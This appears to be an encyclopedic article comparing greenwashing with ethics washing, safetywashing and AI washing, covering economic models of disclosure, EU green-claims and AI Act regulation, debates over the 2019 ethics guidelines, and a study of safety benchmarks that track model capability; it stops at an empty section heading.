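# Ethics washing and safetywashing: the greenwashing comparison in AI governance

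## Greenwashing and what carries over to AI

Greenwashing means making an organisation or product look better for the environment than it is. Critics of governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have borrowed the idea for several related charges. Ethics washing means using ethics talk, guidelines or advisory bodies to look responsible, or to hold off regulation, without changing conduct. Safetywashing means presenting research, models or companies as doing more for AI safety than they do. Openwashing means calling a model open source while withholding parts or permissions that the term implies. All these charges rely on a comparison with environmental claims, which economists have modelled and regulators have tried to police for decades.

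### From the towel card to the grid

The biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986, as Seele and Schultz recount in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (2022). He was describing hotels that left cards in rooms asking guests to reuse their towels to save water and protect the planet. The hotels did not mention that they also wanted to cut their laundry bills. The cards need not have contained any false statements, since reusing towels does save water.

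Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, define greenwashing as the meeting of two behaviours, poor environmental performance and positive communication about it. Crossing performance with communication gives a grid of four cells:

| | Poor performance | Good performance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive communication | Greenwashing firms | Vocal green firms |
| No communication | Silent brown firms | Silent green firms |

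A silent brown firm becomes a greenwasher if it starts to advertise its environmental performance, and a vocal green firm becomes one if its performance slips. They cite General Electric, which ran its "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new federal clean air requirements. For individual products, they cite ten LG refrigerator models that carried the US government's Energy Star label with incorrect energy figures and did not meet the standard.

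Delmas and Burbano treat a firm's environmental performance as fixed, because a firm can change its advertising faster than its factories, and ask what pushes a firm with a poor record to make green claims. Some of the pressure comes from consumers and investors who want green firms, and from rivals who already make such claims. Inside the firm, managers may have publicity quotas to meet, or the marketing department may know little about what the engineers do. Individual managers also tend to be optimistic and to announce a change now while leaving its cost for later, so a firm can greenwash in this way without anyone planning to deceive.

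They put weak regulation first among the drivers of greenwashing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, none from then until 2009, and five in 2009. A firm that ignored an order to stop risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for those responsible.

Simple arithmetic shows why overclaiming pays under such conditions. Suppose that a green reputation is worth g to a firm, that real improvement costs c, and that an empty claim costs nothing to make but has a probability q of being exposed, which would lose the firm F. A polluting firm that only makes the claim can expect g − qF, while one that cleans up first gets g − c. The empty claim is more profitable than improvement whenever qF is smaller than c, and more profitable than silence whenever qF is smaller than g. Buyers cannot measure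 a factory's emissions themselves, so q stays low unless somebody else checks. Delmas and Burbano add that buyers who learn to distrust green claims in general may stop rewarding the honest ones.

### Silence as an answer to accusation

In the model in *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011), it is only partly true that more accusers mean more honesty. The firm cannot lie, because outsiders can verify whatever it publishes, but it can choose what to leave out. The paper uses "greenwash" to mean publishing good news while withholding bad news.

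The firm has two activities. Each turns out well for the environment with probability r, which adds u to the firm's value, or badly, which adds only d. Investors know r. The manager learns each outcome early with probability θ, and outsiders cannot tell what the manager has learned. To investors, an activity about which they have no news is therefore worth the average, m = ru + (1 − r)d. The case that matters is the one in which the manager knows of one success and one failure, and has three options:

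- Publish both. The firm is worth u + d.
- Publish the success alone. Investors wonder whether the manager is hiding a failure or has no news of the other activity, and they price it somewhere between d and m. With probability α an activist discovers the omission and inflicts a loss P, so the firm is worth u, plus that in-between price, minus αP.
- Publish nothing. No penalty can follow, since the firm has claimed nothing. Investors average over every situation in which a manager would keep quiet, including plain ignorance.

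In an invented example, u = 100, d = 0 and θ = 0.5. A clean firm has r = 0.8 and a dirty one has r = 0.2. When the clean firm publishes one success and investors expect greenwash, the odds that its manager is unaware of the other activity's outcome rather than hiding a failure are (1 − θ) to (1 − r)θ, or five to one. Investors therefore price the unreported activity at five sixths of 80, about 67, and the firm at 167. The same steps give the other values below, first with no penalty and then with an expected penalty αP of 60.

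| The manager publishes | Clean firm, no penalty | Clean firm, penalty 60 | Dirty firm, no penalty | Dirty firm, penalty 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The success only | 167 | at most 120 | 111 | at most 60 |
| Nothing | 133 | at least 127 | 22 | at most 29 |

Without a penalty, both firms greenwash. When accusers threaten a campaign against greenwashing, the dirty firm discloses its failure along with its one success, because it still wants credit for the success. Investors already expected little of it, so admitting the failure hurts it less than the campaign would. The clean firm stops disclosing anything, since investors think well of it anyway and publishing a success would add too little to justify the risk. The threat ends greenwashing by both firms, but it leaves the public knowing less about the cleaner one than before.

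The outcome also depends on how much managers know. Once the expected penalty is at least u − d, firms with a mixed record disclose everything if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and nothing if r is above it. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises that threshold from 0.67 to 0.91, so the clean firm would now disclose as well. When investors assume that a manager has the facts, they read silence as bad news. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a reason for public policies that encourage firms to install systems for tracking their own environmental effects.

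The evidence they cite is stronger for confession than for silence. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. Their evidence for silence consists of interviews in which managers said they avoided advertising good deeds for fear of looking self-serving, and the observation that activists denounced BP, which advertised its climate efforts, more than Exxon, which disputed climate change. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016), researchers summarise their study of selective disclosure, which likewise found that scrutiny from civil society affects how far companies greenwash.

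### How Europe polices green claims

The European Union set out to use the law to make greenwashing more likely to be exposed. A European Commission study had found that more than half of green claims were vague, misleading or unfounded, a figure that the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* repeats. Almost half of the 230 ecolabels available in the EU had very weak verification or none.

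Directive (EU) 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, took effect on 27 September 2026 (Clancy, *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, 2026). It bans calling a product "climate neutral" on the basis of carbon offsets. Sellers may now use generic words such as "eco" or "green" only if the whole product is greener than conventional ones and a trustworthy scheme certifies it. Sustainability labels need independent verification. Enforcement will be uneven at first. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups that supports the law, says too many member states were late in writing it into national law.

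In March 2023 the Commission proposed a companion law, the Green Claims Directive, which would have required companies to back explicit claims with recognised scientific evidence and have an accredited independent body check them before publication. Parliament backed the text in March 2024 by 467 votes to 65, with 74 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission 'planning' to withdraw anti-greenwashing rule*, the centre-right European People's Party later asked the Commission to drop the proposal, objecting to the cost and above all to the checks before publication. In June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, but four months later its programme for 2026 still listed it as pending, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*.

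On 4 November 2026, the Commission presented its programme for 2027, which listed the proposal for withdrawal. WKÖ (2026), Austria's federal chamber of commerce, welcomed the decision as a relief for retailers. Gros (2026) had already described the result in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*: companies may not make unfounded claims, but they have no clear way to show that a claim is well founded. The system for checking claims is therefore incomplete even in the field that serves as the model for AI.

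### Machinewashing

Seele and Schultz apply the study of greenwashing to AI by analogy. They define "machinewashing" as a strategy of misleading people, in words or deeds, about the ethics of AI or other algorithmic systems. The term covers ethics washing and its near-synonyms, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi's "bluewashing".

Most elements of greenwashing have a clear counterpart in AI. The claimant is typically a technology company instead of a hotel chain or an oil firm, and "trustworthy AI" and "AI to benefit everyone" replace "eco-friendly" and "all-natural". The audience is still customers, investors, journalists and regulators. Seele and Schultz illustrate the hidden conduct with reporting from the 2019 World Economic Forum in Davos, where business leaders praised "human-centered AI" on stage but privately described a race to automate their own workforces. The incentives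 are also the same, since uncertain regulation is the main driver in both fields and a company that publishes ethical claims about its AI runs little legal risk.

The greenwashing comparison is weakest when it comes to outside checking. Environmental campaigners could appeal to the FTC and similar agencies, and could point to polluted water that anyone could see. Biased decisions and leaks of private data leave less visible traces, and intellectual property law often shields the code behind them. An update can also change what an AI system does after someone has vouched for it, whereas a refrigerator that passes an energy test will use about the same power next month. Seele and Schultz therefore add a category with no green equivalent, which is misleading people through the AI system itself. They also list a shortage of watchdogs among the differences, though that reflects the state of the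 field in 2022 rather than anything inherent to AI. Their model, assembled from earlier definitions and press reports, suggests where to look for machinewashing but doesn't estimate how common it is.

Lyon and Maxwell say their analysis applies equally well to social issues. If it also applies to AI, companies with good reputations may publish less when critics attack companies that publish some safety or ethics findings and spare those that publish none. Companies would find it harder to stay silent if investors knew they were testing their own systems closely.

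AI washing differs from ethics washing in that the firm wants to look advanced rather than responsible. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, defines it as exaggerating or inventing the AI in a product or business, as when a company relabels a rules-based workflow "AI-powered" or advertises a service as fully autonomous while people do part of the work. The two practices overlap in the literature. Elsayed counts ethics pledges with no policy or audit behind them as a type of AI washing, while several of Seele and Schultz's examples of machinewashing are inflated claims about how well IBM's Watson system could help doctors treat cancer. The distinction matters for checking claims, because an engineer with access to a product can usually establish whether it contains a machine-learning model, but it is harder to establish whether the product is ethical.

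### Where the comparison strains

The most common-sense objection to the greenwashing comparison is that ethics and safety are hard to measure. An inspector can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at how it keeps its animals, but there is no agreed measure of how ethical or safe an AI company is, and specialists disagree about which approach to safety is right. A researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy might work instead on preventing faulty medical diagnoses, and she can fairly call this AI safety. A colleague who thinks extinction is the main danger could accuse her of safetywashing, but the accusation would reflect their disagreement without showing that she had misled anyone. Used this way, the word becomes a way to attack people who hold other views.

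The objection has force, but it overstates how easily environmental claims can be checked. In 2009 the FTC charged the retailer Kmart over disposable plates sold as biodegradable. The plates may well have broken down in compost, but most household rubbish goes to landfills, incinerators or recycling plants, where they would not have done so within a reasonable time. As Delmas and Burbano note, the FTC conceded that even a piece of produce might fail that standard. People can check a "biodegradable" claim only to the extent that someone has specified the conditions, and "green" still has no unit of measurement. The EU responded by banning such terms unless a certifier backs them. Claims about AI also vary in how easily they can be checked. Outsiders with access to the record can establish whether a company published the test results it had promised, but they have no standard for judging whether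 passing those tests makes a model safe.

Another doubt about the comparison is that greenwashing is usually understood as chiefly a false claim, whereas ethics washing is often a true commitment that nobody can enforce. The company has adopted the principles, and their existence helps to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. Exposing false claims would not help in such cases, because the company has made none.

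Greenwashing is less of a lie than this contrast suggests. One of Lyon and Maxwell's cases is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it, all on Alaskan routes where the law set strict standards. In a US government programme for voluntary reporting, electric utilities were allowed to report only their successful projects, so they reported cuts in greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2003 while their total emissions rose. Lobbying is not unique to AI either, although Seele and Schultz describe it as going beyond greenwashing. Their table lists legislative lobbying under both headings, and General Electric advertised its environmental work while it fought clean air rules.

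The remaining difference is timing. Lyon and Maxwell's auditor looks for a past failure that the firm kept out of its report. A company that promises to develop AI responsibly may have no such failure to hide when it makes the promise, so an audit would find nothing to punish. The harm is that legislators accepted the promise instead of passing a law, and showing this requires evidence of what they would have done without the promise.

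## Ethics guidelines in place of law, and the call for a binding EU act

In 2018 the European Commission was preparing ethics guidelines for AI but had not yet proposed a law, and critics suspected that the guidelines were taking the law's place. Wagner (2018) argued this in a short essay, *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, which later writers often cite as the source of "ethics washing". In his first note, Wagner credits the term to the internet law scholar Chris Marsden, who gave a talk in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. "Ethics shopping", the other term in the essay's title, had already appeared in a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the EU's ethics advisory body.

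### Rights that nobody can claim

Wagner starts with policymakers who agree that something must be done about technology but disagree on what. A government that cannot or will not regulate can turn to ethics as the soft option, and companies can present the rules they already write for themselves as ethical frameworks. In this sense, he says, ethics is the new industry self-regulation.

His corporate example is Google DeepMind. At a conference, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. She took no responsibility for a scandal over the transfer of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed the British government. The example supports only part of his argument. Data protection law already existed, so the company was using ethics to deflect blame under that law rather than to prevent a new one. An ethnography of Silicon Valley that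 Green (2021) cites in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* supports the argument more directly. Its researchers routinely heard people at ethics events describe ethics as the self-regulation needed to hold off government rules. This is evidence that some in the industry hoped ethics would prevent regulation, but not that it did.

Wagner's main case is the Commission, which had announced that it would base the guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and build on its ethics advisers' principles. He asks why, if the Charter was the basis, the Commission did not simply call for Charter rights to apply to digital technologies. The advisers' principles also differed from the Charter. They included human dignity but left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights, and they added sustainability, which Wagner considers unrelated to fundamental rights.

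A right that appears in a non-binding guideline becomes what Wagner calls a "potential" fundamental right, and nobody can go to court over a breach of it. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them or what they would contain. Wagner concludes that companies would probably have to violate the potential rights often, and in public, before the Commission turned them into real ones. He asks, with some irony, whether people who believe in these rights should violate them as often as possible.

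The argument is strongest for protections that exist only in guidelines. The Charter itself stayed in force, and Wagner praises the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a much stronger approach based on rights. To separate serious or "thick" frameworks from "thin" ones, he proposes six minimum criteria:

1. Early and regular participation by everyone with a stake in the technology.
2. A mechanism for independent outside oversight, which need not be public.
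3. Transparent procedures that explain why decisions were taken.
4. A stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing some values over others.
5. No substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights.
6. A clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

None of the six criteria requires a penalty for breaking the commitments, so a framework could meet them all and still depend on voluntary compliance, except where existing law applies.

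### Five ways to misuse digital ethics

Floridi (2019) shares much of this suspicion in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* but treats guidelines as part of the solution. He lists five risks in moving from ethical principles to practice.

| Risk | Malpractice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Choosing or mixing principles from the many codes available to justify what one already does | Clear, shared and publicly accepted standards |
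| Ethics bluewashing | Making misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to look more digitally ethical than one is | Transparency backed by evidence, education and, in time, certification |
| Ethics lobbying | Using ethics to delay, revise, replace or avoid good and necessary legislation | Good laws, effective enforcement and public exposure |
| Ethics dumping | Doing research elsewhere that would be unacceptable at home, then importing the results | Ethical control of public research funding, and certification of products |
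| Ethics shirking | Doing less ethical work in places where one mistakenly expects less return from it | Clear allocation of responsibility |

Ethics washing, as critics usually mean it, covers both bluewashing and lobbying, though certification would help only against bluewashing.

Companies could easily shop for ethical principles in 2019 because more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics had appeared in two years. Floridi concedes that they differed more in wording than in content. Loose wording still lets a company interpret the principles to suit itself and makes it hard to compare companies.

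In his view, self-regulation can complement the law in three situations, but cannot replace it. The first is when there is no legislation yet, as with experiments in augmented reality. The second is when a law needs ethical interpretation, as with the right to an explanation under the GDPR. The third is when the law permits too much or requires too little. For example, a hospital might refuse to fully automate a medical procedure even though it legally could, and a gig-economy firm might offer better working conditions than the law requires. Lobbying damages this useful kind of self-regulation too, because it makes people suspicious of all self-regulation.

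### The expert group's red lines

Floridi and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the High-Level Expert Group, the 52-member panel that the Commission appointed to write the guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and lobby associations brought the industry's total to 26, half the group. The group also included four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

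Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. The final guidelines of April 2019 referred to "concerns" and "tensions" that organisations should weigh and document, and did not include the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable".

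Most of what is known about the deletion comes from people who opposed it. Metzinger blamed the industry members. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Research by Taylor and Dencik supports Metzinger and Pachl's account. In a passage from that research included in *Technology Ethics in Action*, a special issue published by Green, McNealy and colleagues (2021), corporate participants insist that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document".

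Members from outside industry also had text cut. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent or conscious. Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if it stayed, and only a footnote remained.

The two philosophers judged the result differently. Floridi presented the guidelines as the solution to ethics shopping, since anyone in the EU could now subscribe to one authoritative standard instead of looking for a convenient one. Metzinger called the process ethics washing, meaning that companies keep an ethical debate going to postpone or prevent legislation. In a commentary that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also as the best in the world on the subject.

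Metzinger was accusing the industry of what Floridi calls ethics lobbying, and Floridi's own remedy for that is legislation. They disagreed only over whether the guidelines were useful in the meantime. Floridi's case would have been stronger if the red lines had survived, because a shared standard exposes ethics shopping only if some conduct plainly violates it. Without red lines, two companies can weigh the same tensions, reach opposite conclusions about facial recognition, and both cite the guidelines.

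There is evidence that the guidelines delayed work on regulation at least once. The expert group also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, but it broke off that discussion in November 2018 because members feared the guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta reported that the discussion had still not resumed when the guidelines came out.

### From guidelines to the AI Act

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation. Metzinger and another member of the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, criticized it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They said the Commission had mostly ignored the group's proposals, had not waited for its final results, and had left members to read about the paper in the press. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been a "fig leaf". They welcomed the plan to check AI products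 before sale but objected to limiting it to high-risk sectors. They also noted that the White Paper left out autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on a treaty to ban them.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine prohibited practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Set beside the red lines of 2019, the Act looks like this:

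| Proposed red line | Treatment in the Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Left out: none of the bans concerns weapons, and the Act exempts purely military systems |
| Citizen scoring | Banned, as "social scoring" |
| Automated identification by face | Partly banned: police may not identify people remotely in real time in public places, with some exceptions, and nobody may scrape images indiscriminately to build face databases. Other remote biometric identification counts as high-risk |
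| AI that operates in disguise | Regulated: people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system |

The overlap does not prove that the list led to the bans. One of the list's authors complained in 2020 that the Commission was not listening, and Parliament and the member states' governments changed the proposal before adopting it.

The critics' reasons for wanting a law also differ from the Commission's. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that Europe needed rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". Pachl wanted to know who would be liable when several companies had built a faulty system, and whether users had a right to know that they were talking to a machine. The European Commission starts with the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, may be unable to tell whether the system treated her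 unfairly, and the Commission considers existing law insufficient for such cases. It also wants Europeans to trust AI and use more of it. Its explanation does not mention ethics washing or the failure of self-regulation.

The expert group's most visible legacy is the word "trustworthy", which appears in the title of its guidelines, in the White Paper and in the stated aims of the Act. Metzinger had called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. Showing that the group influenced more than the vocabulary would require drafts or testimony from inside the Commission. The guidelines evidently did not prevent a binding law, but it is unknown whether they delayed it by more than a few months.

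### The postponement of 2026

Many of the Act's main rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Providers of these systems have duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

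The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission requested these standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extension to August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament. The Commission had wanted to tie the delay to the standards' readiness, but the final text set fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) notes.

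The Omnibus loosened some rules and tightened others. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure it. The European Union also added a ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The duty to disclose AI interactions took effect on schedule in August, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

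Some critics of the postponement want stricter rules, but Raposo (2026) objects that the Act regulates too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

The duties for high-risk systems resemble Wagner's potential rights in that they exist on paper, but a person rejected by hiring software in 2026 cannot yet rely on them. Unlike those rights, the duties have a start date that does not depend on how many violations come to light, though legislators have already moved it once.

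General-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, fall under a separate chapter of the Act that already applies. The Commission has not requested standards for these models and instead points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice as a way to comply. The European Parliament notes that the code does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that comes with an official standard. This arrangement is close to what Floridi recommended, in which voluntary rules supplement the law rather than replace it.

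### Ethics bashing

Some critics of ethics washing went on to dismiss ethics altogether. Philip Alston, a human rights expert, joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that such attacks trivialise moral philosophy by equating it with ethics boards and corporate codes. In the longer 2021 version, Bietti identifies three fallacies. Critics set ethics against law, as if judges and legislators made no moral choices. They equate moral inquiry with self-interested politics. They also set ethics against justice, as if ethics concerned only individual conduct and not inequality or power. Calling a company's ethics programme a sham is already a moral judgement, so Bietti thinks critics should argue that morality itself requires enforceable laws and outside checks.

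Bietti still rejects corporate ethics on moral grounds. Companies limit what their ethicists may do, so the work brings society little benefit and loses much of its value as inquiry. An in-house philosopher may be free to ask why a face recognition system makes more errors on black people, but not whether the police should have the system. Even useful work can narrow public debate. She argues that Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, draws attention away from the algorithms that choose what users see.

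Wagner had already conceded much of this. His essay acknowledges that many proponents of ethical approaches think carefully about them, and that ethics is more than a way to pre-empt or evade the law. He wants law and ethics to meet in the design of technology, and he applies his six criteria to human rights frameworks as well as ethical ones. He calls ethics distinct from law, which Bietti resists, but he objects to using one in place of the other. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, a blog post of August 2026, fits her description better. It calls it ridiculous to think that "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics, and says they typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp projects. Bietti allows that there are exceptions.

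For van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, the trouble lies partly in the kind of ethics on offer. Abstract principles are easy to adopt without changing anything. He criticises an article in which Floridi and a co-author, faced with too many lists of principles, combined six of them into another. As an alternative he points to a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. Its members usually agreed about particular cases and began to disagree only when they turned to principles. He would have ethicists study a technology in practice and ask political questions about it:

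- Who does what to whom, and who benefits?
- When is the right moment to act?
- What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate?
- With whom should one work on the answers?

These questions would make it harder to ignore who profits from a system, but a company could still pay for the study and shelve it. Van Maanen says little about funding and lobbying.

Green focuses on those pressures. He proposes judging technology ethics by who defines it and what effects it has, however sound the philosophy. He compares the removal of the red lines to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants treated the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could handle. In both cases, a group showed that it took ethics seriously while leaving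 out the questions most likely to bring in outsiders. Green agrees with Bietti that moral philosophy is essential, but warns its defenders against lending respectability to the corporate version.

### How ethicists get drawn in

Ethicists may provide cover without knowing it. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues (June 2026), describes a law scholar it calls Sarah, whose story is based on a real case. She declined to advise a research project on digital surveillance because its aims conflicted with human rights. Months later she learned that the project had won its grant and that the application had named her as ethics adviser. She complained to the funder and got no answer. A second character, Adam, is more loosely based on reality. He takes a doctoral post studying responsible AI in government alongside a technology firm. His colleagues have promised to put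 his recommendations into practice, but they dispute, set aside or ignore them.

Sarah and Adam eventually notice, but a professor in a sponsored chair may have no way to. A company can fund the chair because it expects a scandal in a few years, while applicants see only an attractive job. It can also support a research group for a long time while the group works on worthwhile subjects and never reaches the most sensitive ones. Nobody has to censor a paper, and every researcher can be sincere. Herzog and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to rely on individual integrity to solve the problem. Universities could examine a whole field's funding, but they gain income and prestige from the same sponsors.

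They propose that academics agree collectively on which work to refuse. This would answer a common justification for staying, that someone less scrupulous would otherwise take the job. The post gives examples but doesn't estimate how often such things happen, and they have asked colleagues to send in their own experiences. One early reply came from Paula Boddington, who has written a book on AI ethics. Almost 20 years ago she took a job studying the ethics of an EU-funded genomics project and found the research already under way. She wrote that there was basically nothing for her to do and that she spent three years making up tasks.

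## Safety scores and open source labels put to the test

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a July 2022 post called *Safetywashing*. He began with the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. By his account, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. As the field attracted more money and talent, more people would have reason to exaggerate what their projects contributed. His example was a new company that planned to train AI models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

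Scholl qualified both examples in footnotes, saying that the Chevron figures came from a book that might be misleading and that he knew the AI company's plans only from its website. He guessed that the company's work would make advanced AI more dangerous, but said he might be missing something. The word "safetywashing" was not entirely new, either. One reader commented that people in AI ethics had often used it in 2018, and Scholl replied that he had searched for it before writing and found little.

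A company can safetywash without making a false statement. It can pick whichever approach to safety suits it, or use "safety" to mean other things the public wants, such as a chatbot that avoids hateful remarks. It can also set up a safety team and show it off to journalists but give it little power. Outsiders would need to know a good deal about the company to prove any of this, but they can examine published test scores.

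### Comparing safety scores with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with Scholl's post, studies one form of the practice, passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. It examines safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models.

The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability in areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the 12 sets of scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the capabilities score, accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. Llama-3 70B, for example, scores 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scores −7.56.

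Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each safety ranking agreed with the capabilities ranking. When there are no ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Five invented models and three invented safety tests show how it works, with rank 1 for the most capable or safest model.

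| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test X | Rank on test Y | Rank on test Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| D, sum of squared differences | | 2 | 20 | 38 |
| Correlation | | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

Ren and colleagues measure how closely models' scores on a safety test track their general capabilities. They call this measure the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage, so 0.9 becomes 90%. They reversed some safety scores so that a higher one always means safer. A high positive correlation means that a model's capability nearly predicts its safety score, a correlation of zero means that capability gives no clue, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

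| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated strings of text designed to defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
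| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A capabilities score that explains 70.8% of the variation in capability benchmarks has a correlation of about 84% with a typical one, since 84% is the square root of 70.8%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general ability about as strongly as ordinary capability benchmarks do. A company that trains a larger model can expect higher scores on both, even if none of its staff worked on ethics or truthfulness. If it then advertises those scores as progress on safety, it is safetywashing in Ren and colleagues' sense.

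"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" accuses Google DeepMind of presenting a measure of general capabilities as a safety result. The measure comes from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, which can lead a model to fall back on stereotypes, while in a comparison set the passage supplies the answer. Google DeepMind reported accuracy on the comparison set, which mostly reflects reading ability and has a 76.8% correlation with general capabilities. For the ambiguous questions, the correlation is −37.3%.

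About half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with capability. They treat correlations below 40% as low. More capable models were no better at resisting GCG attacks, so a company whose model resists them has probably worked on that problem specifically. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a company that reduces it is working against the trend. WMDP has a strong negative correlation with capability because it is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, and models that know more in general also know more about weapons.

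### How the Brier score mixes two things

Researchers use the Brier score to measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its record, but this safety measure can improve when calibration has not changed. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

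If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly and always states confidence c, the score is (a − c)² + a(1 − a). Only the first term measures calibration, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises above one half.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | (a − c)² | a(1 − a) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong, calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
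| Strong, overconfident | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The two calibrated models estimate their own accuracy equally well, but the stronger one gets a far better score. Even the overconfident model, which reports certainty but is wrong one time in ten, scores much better than the perfectly calibrated weak model.

Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1% for root mean square calibration error, which measures only calibration. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy changes little. But Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to an agreement to use it only in this way once a benchmark became popular. They recommend measures that exclude capability by design, and want the creators of new safety benchmarks to publish how strongly their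 benchmarks correlate with capabilities.

### What a correlation can and cannot show

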